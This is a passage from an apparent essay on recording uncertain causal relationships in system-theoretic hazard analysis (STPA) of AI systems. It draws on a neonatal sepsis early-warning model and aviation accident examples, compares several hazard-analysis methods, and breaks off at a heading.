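# Handling causal uncertainty in system-theoretic hazard analysis of AI systems

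## Hazards, causes and the kinds of uncertainty about them

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies what could cause harm before the harm occurs. Engineers who build nuclear power plants and passenger aircraft have long depended on it, and some researchers now apply it to systems that contain machine-learning models. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its users model a system as a set of controllers, the actions those controllers take and the feedback they receive, then search the model for ways the system could cause serious harm. Like any such method, STPA depends on what the analysts know. They are often unsure whether a suspected cause is real, and some causes never occur to them.

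*Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) begins with an imagined meeting in which both problems occur. Safety engineers, project managers and operators are reviewing a system's hazards before a flight trial. The operators ask whether one item of equipment can work in a certain flight profile, but nobody knows, because the working procedures from the design phase contain no operating specifications. The project managers knew about this gap but never followed it up, because they had not expected it to need attention after the design phase. A junior engineer worries that the pilot, who will have several tasks to juggle during the flight, might be distracted. The meeting has not considered this, and the engineer, who is inexperienced and cannot tell whether such distraction would be dangerous, does not mention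 it.

Both worries are unconfirmed, since the equipment may work well in that profile and the pilot may cope. The safety work is still liable to omit them, one because the people who knew about it thought it could wait, and the other because the only person who had thought of it said nothing.

### Losses, hazards and causes

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, defines a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable because they lose something they value. Examples include death, injury, property damage, a leak of sensitive information and the failure of a mission. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the closest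 city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard does not always lead to a loss; for example, the wind may carry the material out to sea.

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations and technology that work together and that analysts treat as one system. The flight trial is one such system, and includes the aircraft, the pilot, the managers and the documents that the managers failed to complete. In a causal relationship, one thing in or around such a system affects another. Leong and colleagues allow either thing to be an entity, state, behaviour or event, including one that belongs to a neighbouring system.

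They also use "hazard" more loosely than the *Handbook* does. Their examples include component failures and unsafe human behaviour, whereas Leveson and Thomas give "operator is distracted" as a typical beginner's mistake of listing a cause as a hazard. An analyst who lists distraction as a hazard can stop there, but listing it as a cause requires the analyst to say what dangerous state of the aircraft it could produce, such as flying too close to the ground. The analyst can then ask what else might produce the same state.

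On the stricter usage, the junior engineer's suspicion is about a cause. He does not know whether the workload will distract the pilot, nor whether a distracted pilot could bring the aircraft into a hazardous state at that point in the flight. A causal relationship can be uncertain in either of these ways, and each requires different evidence to settle. A simulator rehearsal might answer the first question, while the second needs someone who understands the manoeuvre.

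### From broken parts to failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis focus mainly on things that break. In the *Handbook*'s example of a tank explosion, moisture corrodes the tank, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. Because each event leads to the next, an engineer can prevent the accident by making one of the events less likely or by putting a barrier between two of them, and can estimate the risk by combining their probabilities.

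This works if the parts behave in the whole system as they do in isolation, and no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect them. Leveson and Thomas accept that those assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems. They argue that software has made systems so complex that accidents now happen even when every component does what it was designed to do. Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The software detected touchdown through sensitive sensors on the landing legs, which also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The sensors had not broken and the software followed its requirements, but it treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

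People can be part of the same pattern. The *Handbook* also describes a 2012 landing in Moscow. A soft touchdown in a crosswind left too little weight on the wheels for the aircraft to detect that it was on the ground, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed, as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

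Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, a pilot or a regulator, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and is supposed to keep it within safe limits. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which can be because parts break, feedback is missing, the controller's model of the process's state is wrong, or the instructions were wrong from the start. In this model, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone.

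STPA is a four-step procedure for looking for such failures in advance. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by specifying which losses they want to prevent, where the system ends, and which of its states are hazards. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. Next they identify the circumstances in which giving, withholding or mistiming each control action would lead to a hazard. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe action might fail to take effect.

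### Chance and ignorance

The move from failure chains to control also changes what analysts are uncertain about. Tanks fail from metal fatigue more or less at random, and with data on enough tanks, analysts can estimate how often. Leveson and Thomas point out that putting a probability on a chain of events assumes this kind of randomness, which software and human behavior lack. The flaw in the lander's requirements had no failure rate. It was there from the day the engineers settled the requirements, but no one had noticed it.

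Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation, as in metal fatigue or the throw of a die. More study does not tell anyone how the next throw will fall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Whether the equipment discussed in the safety meeting can operate in the planned flight profile is an epistemic question, because it has an answer that a test or a phone call to the manufacturer might provide.

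A single number often combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the *Handbook*, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The figure was an estimate of chance, but it also depended on the maker understanding how the batteries behaved in service. Two malfunctions so close together are much stronger evidence that the maker didn't understand this than that it was unlucky. So a low calculated probability of failure may still leave a lot of epistemic uncertainty.

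Leong and colleagues think that epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable throughout a system's life. Specifications are loose during design, acquisition involves several teams with their own interests, and in operation the system encounters environments and partner systems that nobody had considered. This uncertainty does not shrink steadily as work proceeds, because a system that looked simple and predictable during design can become harder to predict once it begins to interact with other systems.

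### Known and unknown uncertainty

Leong and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into known and unknown uncertainties. A known uncertainty is a question that the analysts have asked but cannot yet answer, like the operators' question about the equipment. An unknown uncertainty is a question they have not thought to ask.

The junior engineer has thought of distraction and knows that he cannot assess it, so it is a known uncertainty for him but an unknown one for the others in the room, who have not thought of it. The definition refers to what "we" know, so the classification depends on who "we" are. For hazard analysis, it is probably most useful to count only what the team has raised and written down, since later engineers will work from that. On this reading, distraction is still an unknown uncertainty when the meeting ends, even though the junior engineer could have described it.

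In a purer version of the case, the person who knows has no doubt. The *Handbook* describes the noise from the lander's legs as expected behaviour, which suggests that somebody in the project knew about it, but that knowledge had not reached the software requirements. Research would have been the wrong remedy, because the fact was already available. The project needed a way for the people who understood the legs to find out what the people writing the software were assuming.

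Nobody can give a current example of their own unknown uncertainty, because naming the question means they have already thought of it. Leong and colleagues make use of this. If a prompt gets an analyst to consider a plausible cause, the cause moves from unknown to known uncertainty, even though nobody has yet learned whether it is dangerous. The junior engineer's remark does not make the pilot any more or less likely to be distracted, but somebody can now investigate the possibility.

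Convincing examples therefore come from the past. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-hire company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on the state's ferries, the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Anyone who has heard the story can ask the next ferry operator about the security features of hire cars, but it is much harder to see how an analyst would have thought to ask beforehand.

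It is reasonable to call a worry a known uncertainty once someone can say what information would settle it. A hypothetical example is "Will the pilot have to change radio frequency during the steepest part of the descent?" "Something might go wrong with the crew" covers the junior engineer's worry, but it is too general to qualify because it is true of every flight and gives nobody anything to check. Leong and colleagues observe that the more general a piece of information is, the more uncertainty it carries.

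A question that a team has recognized can also be forgotten. The project managers knew about the missing specifications but did not resolve them. If those managers move to other jobs without leaving a record, their successors will be in the same position as a team that never asked about the specifications.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can identify early in development "unknown unknowns" that previously came to light only in operation. But Leong and colleagues, who name STPA among the methods they want to extend, say that existing techniques tend to ignore unknown uncertainties. Both could be partly right. A team drawing a control structure has to ask questions, such as what feedback a pilot receives, but these are mainly about the controllers and links that somebody thought to draw.

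### A warning system for preterm infants

The same questions arise for a machine-learning model in development at a hospital in the Netherlands. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses it as one of three case studies in applying STPA to AI. The model estimates how likely a preterm infant is to have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that appears after the first week of life. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and laboratory tests tend to confirm the infection only when it is well advanced. Clinicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have harmful side effects. An earlier warning would let clinicians test and treat sooner. At the time of the analysis, the model was running in shadow mode, meaning that clinicians did not use its predictions for diagnosis.

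The model's developers, van den Berg, Medina, Loohuis and colleagues (2023), describe it in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*. They used the records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier and admitted between 2008 and 2019. They compared 292 infants who had late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who did not, using blood cultures to classify them. The model's inputs come from heart rate and oxygen saturation, which monitors recorded every minute. Rismani and colleagues call the model a linear regression. However, the developers list logistic regression, but not linear regression, among their three techniques and report their main result for an "LR" algorithm, so "LR" very likely means logistic regression.

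That result was an AUC of 0.73 at the moment when clinicians first suspected sepsis. This means the model would score a random infant with sepsis above a random infant without it about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers also replayed whole hospital stays with hourly predictions and several alarm thresholds. The model caught at least 47% of the sepsis cases before clinicians had suspected them, without exceeding three alarms a day, the limit the developers had set to avoid alarm fatigue. This is promising for a simulation, but no clinician was responding to the alarms, so it is weak evidence of what doctors would do with them.

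Rismani and colleagues list the people who influence the outcome or have a stake in it: infants and their parents, physicians and nurses, hospital management, and the research and development team. The losses they want to prevent include death or injury to an infant, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation and breaches of patient privacy. On the ward, a physician decides whether to order a blood culture, what to diagnose and whether to prescribe. Well before that, the developers have decided which infants to include, which measurements to use, how to label each case and where to set the alarm.

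Rismani and colleagues count it as a hazard on the ward when a physician diagnoses sepsis too late, diagnoses it wrongly and prescribes antibiotics, or misunderstands the model's output. By the *Handbook*'s standard, the misunderstanding looks more like a cause of the other two.

Some of the uncertainty is aleatory. Two infants with the same infection will not show exactly the same heart rate, and no amount of further study will remove all of that variation. Whether the model would do as well on another ward is a known epistemic uncertainty. *Validation of three late onset sepsis prediction models*, a study of 49 infants in a single neonatal unit, cites the scarcity of independent checks on models of this general kind as a reason for concern about using them in clinics. The labels are another source of known epistemic uncertainty, because an infant whose infection the blood culture missed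 would have entered the data as a healthy comparison, and the developers' figures alone do not show how often that happened.

Suppose, as an invented example of an unknown uncertainty, that nurses on the ward know that the oxygen sensor tends to slip off an infant's foot during feeding, and that the monitor then stores a run of falsely low readings. The nurses treat this as an everyday nuisance, but it is missing from the hazard analysis because the developers work from stored records and have never watched a feed. Once a nurse mentions it to a developer, the team can record as an open question whether slipped sensors set off false alarms, or hide real ones, often enough to change what the physicians do.

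## How STPA and related methods record causal relationships

Once the nurse has mentioned the slipping sensor, the developers have to record it in their hazard analysis. An engineer who opens the analysis two years later will find an arrow or a line in a table, and will have to guess how sure its author was. STPA gives analysts several places to record a cause, and other methods give them different ones, but most of these leave little room to express doubt.

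### From a loss to a loss scenario

The worst loss in the sepsis example is the death or injury of a preterm infant. One hazard Rismani and colleagues list for the ward is that the physician diagnoses late-onset sepsis too late.

Analysts have to link every hazard to the losses it could lead to. Rismani and colleagues do this in a grid where they mark each cell TRUE or FALSE, with no third value for "unsure". Late diagnosis is marked TRUE for loss of life, reputation and quality, and FALSE for loss of time and privacy. TRUE means only that the hazard could produce the loss under the worst surrounding conditions. FALSE is harder to interpret. The same case study lists a longer hospital stay among the effects of sepsis, so a late diagnosis could plausibly lead to a loss of time. The analysts may have had a narrower kind of efficiency in mind, or they may not have considered that cell carefully.

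Rismani and colleagues then draw two versions of the ward's control structure. In the first, the physician is at the top and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and prescribing for the infant. The early-warning system sends the physician alarms, which count as feedback because the physician does not have to use them. In the second, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so the system moves above the physician and its alarm becomes a third control action.

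The model was still in shadow mode, so the hospital's eventual rule was not yet known, and drawing both versions records that uncertainty accurately. But the number of diagrams doubles with each open yes-or-no question, so ten questions would need 1,024 diagrams.

Leveson and Thomas explain that an arrow in such a diagram shows only that the design includes some way to send the command or information. The message may not arrive, it may be wrong, or the recipient may ignore it. An analyst who draws an arrow from the early-warning system to the physician is therefore claiming only that the system could affect the physician, not how strongly or how often.

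The third step asks when a control action would be dangerous. Rismani and colleagues include the case of a physician who fails to order a blood culture when the infant needs one. Leveson and Thomas want five parts in every unsafe control action, and with all five the entry might read:

- Source: the physician
- Type: does not provide
- Control action: the order for a blood culture
- Context: while the infant has late-onset sepsis
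- Link to hazard: late diagnosis

The *Handbook* requires the context to be the true state of affairs. "When needed" is too vague to identify that state. "When the physician thinks the infant is well" describes a belief, which belongs in the next step as a possible cause. The finished entry is a conditional claim that if the infant has sepsis and the physician does not order the test, then in the worst case the diagnosis comes too late. The entry stays in the analysis even though a colleague might order the test an hour later. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work.

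The last step explains how the physician could come to withhold the order. In one possible loss scenario, the infant has sepsis, but the physician thinks the risk is low because no alarm has sounded. The sensor came off during a feed, and its false readings hid the pattern that would have triggered the alarm. In another, the system works and the alarm sounds, but the physician has stopped acting on alarms because so many recent ones were false. Rismani and colleagues describe this kind of alarm fatigue, but the slipped sensor is an invented example.

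Every "because" in a loss scenario is a separate causal claim. In the slipped-sensor scenario, the nurse has seen the sensor come off, and the monitor's logs could show whether false readings follow. Nobody has checked whether those readings can make the model miss an infection. The developers could study whether a silent alarm reassures physicians only by observing some physicians. The scenario words all these claims the same way, so a reader cannot tell the nurse's observation from the developers' guess.

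### What the notation leaves unmarked

A missing arrow is ambiguous too. It may mean that one thing has no influence on another, that nobody considered the possibility, or that the influence was left out to simplify the diagram. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the ward diagram for this last reason, although they expected both to be involved. Their text explains the omission, but someone who sees only the diagram could conclude from the missing arrow between nurse and physician that nurses do not matter.

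Some influences are missing because the notation has no good way to show them. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that control structures do not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. A foot kicking off a sensor is another example. Rismani and colleagues add that describing everything as control and feedback makes it hard to capture joint decisions and social influence. For example, a junior doctor might hesitate to order a test because a senior colleague seemed unworried, even though the colleague gave no instruction.

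The same problem affects completed loss scenarios. The Mars Polar Lander's engines shut down because software mistook a false signal for a landing, while the slipped sensor is something that might happen. Both are valid scenarios, but the standard form has no field to record that investigators have accepted the first and nobody has tested the second. By Rismani and colleagues' rule of thumb, analysts can easily find two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. The twelve unsafe control actions found for the ward would therefore produce 24 to 60 scenarios, with no record of which are established and which are untested.

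Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method for finding behaviour that engineers should prevent whether or not it is probable, so they do not sort scenarios by likelihood. When prevention is easy, this avoids a lot of argument about probabilities. On the ward, however, the remedies conflict. The developers could guard against hidden infections by lowering the alarm threshold, but this would produce more false alarms and make physicians more likely to ignore them. Before changing the threshold, the developers need some idea of which scenario is the bigger problem on this ward, so they need to know what evidence supports each one.

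### Where analysts can note what they do not know

The *Handbook* tells analysts to write down assumptions and suggests a place for them at each step. Alongside the list of losses, they should note any they deliberately excluded. With the control structure, they should record each controller's responsibilities and any assumptions that the labels are too short to convey. They can add a comment to an unsafe control action to explain the reasoning behind it. They can also mark a type of unsafe action as not applicable, and the *Handbook* advises reviewers to check that it doesn't apply.

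The *Handbook* marks missing numbers with a placeholder. One of its constraints requires an aircraft to decelerate within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing. Engineers can later search for "TBD" to find every figure the team still has to settle.

Leveson and Thomas treat missing explanations in a similar but less formal way. In one example, an aircraft lands but its automatic brakes do not engage, because the brake controller has received no sign of touchdown and acts as if the aircraft were still flying. The example stops there with a note in angle brackets: "Why? This scenario needs to be finished." On the next page, they finish it with a list of possible reasons that ends with "Etc." The wheels might slide on a wet runway without spinning fast enough, filtering might delay the speed signal, a crosswind might produce conflicting indications, or a sensor or switch might fail.

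Two of those reasons are linked to accidents, the crosswind landing in Moscow and a landing on a very wet runway in which the aircraft ran into a small hill. The *Handbook* cites no accident for the delay from filtering. That delay may be just as real a danger, but the finished scenario lists it beside the others without noting the difference. While the scenario was incomplete, the note showed that something was unknown. Finishing the scenario removed the note, even though the team may have filled the gap with a guess.

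Leveson and Thomas say that a scenario the designers cannot eliminate or adequately control should pass to the people who operate the system, who then need their own controls. The analysis should also produce leading indicators, which are signs that a design assumption was wrong or no longer holds. This is useful, but the operators would receive the slipped sensor as a danger to manage and might not be told that it was originally a question somebody should answer.

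### How STPA could find "unknown unknowns"

The claim that STPA identifies "unknown unknowns" early in development depends largely on its prompts, which help the analyst think of causes. For every control action, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller did not provide it, provided it when it should not, provided it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or applied it too long. The three control actions on the ward therefore give twelve questions. Rismani and colleagues also report twelve unsafe control actions, but the match may be a coincidence because one question can lead to several unsafe control actions or none.

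Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". The *Handbook* treats wrong content as a variety of providing an action when it is unsafe, so the control actions with inappropriate content mentioned in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) are not a fifth category. The *Handbook* also has analysts check separately for amounts that are too small or too large and for the wrong direction. The claim of completeness is reasonable if it is only about the ways an action can go wrong. It does not cover the contexts in which that could happen, which analysts still have to think of themselves.

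In the scenario step, analysts also ask whether the controller could fail, whether its rules for choosing actions are wrong or outdated, and whether another controller could send it an unsafe instruction. They ask whether its process model could be wrong because feedback is false, late, misread or absent. They then trace the feedback back to the sensor and the control action forward to the process it is supposed to change.

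On the ward, this could well help a developer identify the slipped sensor. One prompt is whether a sensor might respond inadequately to what it is measuring. To answer it, the developer would have to consider how an oxygen reading could be wrong while an infant was deteriorating. A nurse in the room may know the answer at once. Without one, the developer might write "sensor failure" and move on, because the prompt doesn't include the details of how the sensor could fail.

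Drawing the diagram can expose gaps before the analyst starts on the prompts. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a controller that has to choose between actions without the feedback it needs to choose safely. Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found missing feedback between the people who prepare a dataset and the people who later train a model on it. The gap is fairly easy to notice once the diagram shows both groups.

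But the prompts cover only what is in the diagram. With no nurse in the ward diagram, analysts have no nurse's control actions to examine, so they aren't prompted to ask what would happen if a nurse silenced an alarm or took the blood sample late. The ferry system that came to a halt because of hire cars is a harder case, because a diagram of captains, engines and loading crews would not have prompted analysts to ask about anti-theft devices. The *Handbook* does tell analysts to consider disturbances from outside the system and conditions that nobody has anticipated, but it doesn't tell them where to look.

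Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed how people applied STPA to systems that use machine learning and found that the control loops did not extend to collecting data and building the model. To address this, they proposed a version called DeepSTPA that includes these steps, and compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. If an analyst had drawn only the car, its sensors and its brakes, the diagram would have had no arrow where the analyst could record a question about mislabelled training data.

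A more detailed diagram gives the team more prompts but takes more work. Leveson and Thomas say that an analysis can begin with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and that the team can add detail as it learns. This is sensible advice as long as the team discovers what it left out. If the first diagram omits the nurse, the team will add one only if somebody notices the omission, whether by talking to ward staff or by consulting a general list of causes.

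The prompts make the search for causal factors more systematic, but they can't ensure that it is complete. The introduction to the *Handbook* therefore goes too far when it says that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses".

### Thomas's formal scenarios

John Thomas, who wrote the *Handbook*'s chapter on basic STPA with its scenario prompts, has since developed a stricter procedure for that step. He quotes a complaint that identifying unsafe control actions works well but that writing scenarios feels "ad-hoc". In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), he divides scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things first go wrong:

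- Class 1: the controller receives correct information but still acts unsafely. The ignored alarm belongs here.
- Class 2: the controller acts unsafely because its information is wrong or missing, as with the slipped sensor.
- Class 3: the controller acts safely, but the action does not get through properly. For example, the physician orders a culture and the laboratory never receives the request.
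- Class 4: the action gets through, but the process does not respond as it should. The laboratory might run the culture and miss the infection.

Each class has a template. For Class 1, the analyst copies the unsafe control action and adds that an input correctly showed the context. In the ward example, the result is "the physician does not order a blood culture while the infant has late-onset sepsis, and the alarm correctly indicates sepsis". The analyst then asks why the physician would make that decision, and has to consider both failures and reasons that involve no failure.

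Another tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), has analysts write broad scenarios and look for solutions to them before refining the scenarios into detailed causes and looking for solutions to those. Thomas again uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. In the broad Class 1 scenario, the software shuts down the engines in mid-air although its touchdown input correctly shows that the lander has not landed. One obvious solution is to require that the software never cuts the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this requirement, and Thomas says this contributed to the crash.

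This order of work also helps when causes are uncertain, an advantage Thomas does not dwell on. An engineer could have written that requirement without knowing that the legs would produce false signals as they unfolded. Similarly, the sepsis developers could require the system to warn the physician whenever it has no trustworthy oxygen reading. This would help if the sensor slipped, a cable worked loose, or something happened that nobody had imagined, as long as the software could recognise that the reading was bad. A broad solution can protect against causes the team has not identified, although they cannot know how many it covers.

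When a broad scenario needs refining, the quick method is to ask people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes in a real project that Thomas describes. In the slower method, analysts work through a general model of a controller, considering its responsibilities, how it chooses actions, what it believes, how it interprets inputs, what mode it is in and what other inputs it receives.

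Thomas acknowledges that the new procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach and learn. It is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out, though in some cases it took less time. He claims that it makes analysts more consistent with one another, reduces repetition and gives clear criteria for deciding when the work is finished. He lists trials over eight years, in fields from nuclear power to car software, and says that all of them found causes that analysts had previously overlooked. These results are encouraging, but they come from the procedure's inventor, in tutorial slides that do not give the number or seriousness of the extra causes.

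He also says that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof might show that a team had considered every class for every unsafe control action in its diagram, but it would not cover the nurse, who is not in the diagram. Within the diagram, the four classes make some gaps easier to see. If the team has written nothing under Class 3 for the blood test, a reviewer can ask whether the team looked for causes and found none, or never looked.

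### The same suspicion in other methods

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes through logical gates. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs below it is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate means that all of them are necessary together. Suppose the top event is that the physician orders the blood culture too late. Let *S* stand for a slipped sensor hiding the infection from the model, *M* for the model scoring the infant too low despite good readings, and *C* for the clinicians not noticing the symptoms themselves. A small tree would then have this logic:

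late order = (*S* OR *M*) AND *C* = (*S* AND *C*) OR (*M* AND *C*)

By putting *S* in the tree, the analyst asserts that *S* and *C* together are sufficient for a late order, which is a stronger claim than an arrow in STPA. An analyst who is not sure that a slipped sensor can hide an infection has to either include *S* as if it could or leave it out. Giving *S* a low probability does not record this uncertainty, because a well-understood but rare event could have the same probability.

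In a fault tree, a diamond marks an undeveloped event, one whose causes the analysts have not pursued, either because they lack information or because they think it would not be worth the effort. A diamond around *S* would mean that nobody has worked out why sensors slip, or that nobody thought it important. It would not indicate doubt about whether *S* belongs under that gate. Ordinary fault trees also have no loops, so they are awkward for representing the ignored alarm, where each false alarm makes the physician a little less likely to respond to the next one.

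In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with one part and asking how it could fail and what would follow. The row for the oxygen sensor might read "loses contact with foot; false readings; infection goes undetected". In many versions, the analyst then rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings. With ratings of 9, 3 and 7, the slipped sensor would score 189. The score would be the same whether the 3 was a guess or came from a year of counting how often sensors slip. If the form has a remarks column, the analyst can explain the basis for the rating there.

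Early ratings can also end an inquiry too soon. Leveson and Thomas report that engineers on real projects often wrongly dismiss hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely at the concept stage, even though reasonable causes for them exist. Leveson and Thomas are also wary of listing causes one at a time, as FMEA does. If "sensor slips" and "physician is tired of alarms" appear on separate lines, analysts can easily miss what happens when both are true at once.

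A Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, is a structured meeting in which a team goes through the design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to what each part is supposed to do. Applying "less" to the oxygen reading gives a reading lower than the infant's true level, and the team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. HAZOP starts from a deviation instead of a failure, so the sensor need not have broken. The worksheet usually has a column for actions, so a team that doesn't know how often sensors slip can assign somebody to ask the nurses. Of the methods here, this is probably the most practical place for an open question, because someone is responsible for answering it. But after the team closes the action, the cause may remain in the causes column with no record of how good the answer was.

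The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, describes the activities that normally make a system work. Each activity is a function with up to six aspects: input, output, time, control, preconditions and resources. The output of one function can be a precondition of another. Analysts consider how ordinary variations in several functions might combine to produce an unwanted result. For example, "measure oxygen" needs the sensor to stay in contact with the skin, and "feed the infant" can disturb that contact even when the nurse feeds the infant correctly. A team describing everyday work on the ward would have a good chance of hearing about this. If analysts name a precondition but no function that provides it, the model is incomplete. A line between two functions shows only that they could affect each other, much like an arrow in STPA.

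ISO 21448 is unusual in explicitly accounting for unknown scenarios, though it is a standard for road vehicles and would not apply to the ward. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot handle low sun. It divides driving scenarios into four areas: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. Developers try to reduce the two unsafe areas, partly through testing that may reveal unknown scenarios.

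If the scheme were applied to the sepsis system, the slipped sensor would belong in one of the unknown areas until the nurse mentioned it. Nobody could have said which one, because nobody had thought of the scenario. Her report would make the scenario known, but the team still could not say whether it was safe. The four areas have no separate place for a scenario that people have described but cannot yet judge. A cautious team would treat it as unsafe, which protects the infants but makes it look like a scenario that the team has shown to be dangerous.

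The table shows where a team using each method could record that a causal relationship is unknown, and what a later reader still could not tell from that record.

| Method | Where an open question can go | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Comments, "TBD" values, an unfinished scenario or an alternative diagram | Whether a finished scenario is established or merely conceivable |
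| Thomas's procedure | A broad scenario that still lacks detailed causes | Whether the team looked for causes and found none, or never looked |
| Fault tree | A diamond for an undeveloped event | Whether the event can really contribute to the one above it |
| FMEA | A remarks column, if the form has one | Whether a rating comes from data or a guess |
| HAZOP | An action with a named owner | How good the answer was once the team closed the action |
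| FRAM | An aspect that connects to no other function | Whether a connection has ever mattered in practice |
| ISO 21448 | The two unknown areas, for scenarios nobody has yet described | Whether a scenario in the unsafe area is proven dangerous or only suspect |

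## The separate record of uncertain causes

When the nurse mentions that oxygen sensors slip off during feeds, the developers could add "displaced sensor" to a general list of things that go wrong in hospitals, or they could record an open question about their own early-warning system. Leong and colleagues provide for both. Their catalogue, HOT-PIE, lists kinds of cause under six headings (human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment) to help analysts find causes they would otherwise miss. Analysts record suspected causes in a particular system separately and track them until somebody can settle them. Leong and colleagues say little about why the two should stay apart, but the case for separating them is fairly strong.

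### Why the record is separate

An entry in the catalogue, such as "fatigue", means that researchers or investigators have found this kind of cause somewhere, but doesn't show whether it is present on the ward. An entry in the record is a claim about one system, for example that a slipped sensor on this ward may prevent this model from detecting an infection. Watching the feeds for two weeks could disprove that claim, but it would not be a reason to change the catalogue, which is meant for many other systems too.

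If the developers kept everything in one list, someone working through the prompts might tick "fatigue" because it seemed relevant to night shifts. A year later the tick would look the same as the nurse's report, and a manager might change the rota to fix a problem nobody had observed. The team is at least as likely to overlook a real open question. The version of the catalogue in *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018), which Leong developed for his doctoral thesis, has more than three hundred prompts, and a team that finds most of them irrelevant could easily skip the few that describe such a question.

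Closing an entry in a merged list also causes problems. In one of Leong and colleagues' examples, the analysts of a new aircraft do not know whether ground crews have enough training to handle an emergency in bad weather. If the analysts learn that the crews follow a recognised international runway-safety programme, they can stop worrying about those crews. But if they also delete "training" from the shared list, analysts on the next project won't be prompted to check it, even though that project's crews may have had none.

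Information can still pass from the record to the catalogue. If the developers confirm that slipped sensors hide infections, the catalogue's editors might add "routine care displaces a sensor" as a new prompt. The ward's figures should stay in the ward's record because they could mislead a hospital with different sensors.

### The 2017 procedure

In the procedure that Leong and colleagues published in 2017, analysts use the catalogue to look for causal relationships. They add the "specific and definite" ones directly to the hazard analysis and put those that are plausible but uncertain in the record. They re-evaluate the uncertain ones when they get new information, such as a test result or the specification of a component that did not exist earlier. This work continues for the life of the system, ideally as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is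 safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

The ground crew example comes from Leong and colleagues' trial of this procedure on a fictitious aircraft in ARP 4761, an industry standard for assessing civil aircraft safety. They examined how the aircraft slows after landing and found three causes that the standard's own example does not make obvious. The pilot might be distracted, a wet runway might stop the automatic brakes from detecting touchdown, and the ground crews might lack training. They sent the first two to the hazard analysis and kept the training question for later. The international programme might settle it, or later checks might reveal that ground crews and pilots follow different emergency procedures, which would make the lack of training a potential hazard.

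The paper gives no test for telling definite causes from uncertain ones. It counts distraction as definite here, although the junior engineer in the imagined safety meeting could not assess it. One reason for setting the training question aside is that a team at this stage may want to concentrate on the aircraft's design, which is sensible but unrelated to how uncertain the cause is. A team should probably record which reason applies, so that it can pass on questions outside its remit and gather evidence on those it cannot yet answer.

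Leong and colleagues fitted the procedure into an older, three-step version of STPA. In Leong's description, analysts draw the control structure, then identify unsafe control actions and the "control flaws" behind them, and then write safety requirements. Analysts search for uncertain causes in the first two steps. The table matches these steps to the four steps of the current *Handbook* and gives a possible entry for the sepsis system at each.

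| Present step of STPA | Place in the older version | Possible entry in the ward's record |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | No separate step | Does a late diagnosis also cost the hospital time? |
| Model the control structure | Control structure | Will the hospital require physicians to use the system? |
| Identify unsafe control actions | Unsafe control actions and control flaws | How late can a blood culture be before the delay harms an infant? |
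| Identify loss scenarios | Unsafe control actions and control flaws | Can a slipped sensor hide an infection? |

The 2017 procedure does not cover the definition of losses and hazards, although doubts also arise there. For example, Rismani and colleagues had to mark each link between a hazard and a loss TRUE or FALSE in a grid. Leong also argues that STPA's reliance on closed control loops makes it hard to document an uncertainty that does not fit into such a loop. An entry in the separate record needs only a suspected cause and effect.

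### Deciding which doubts to pursue first

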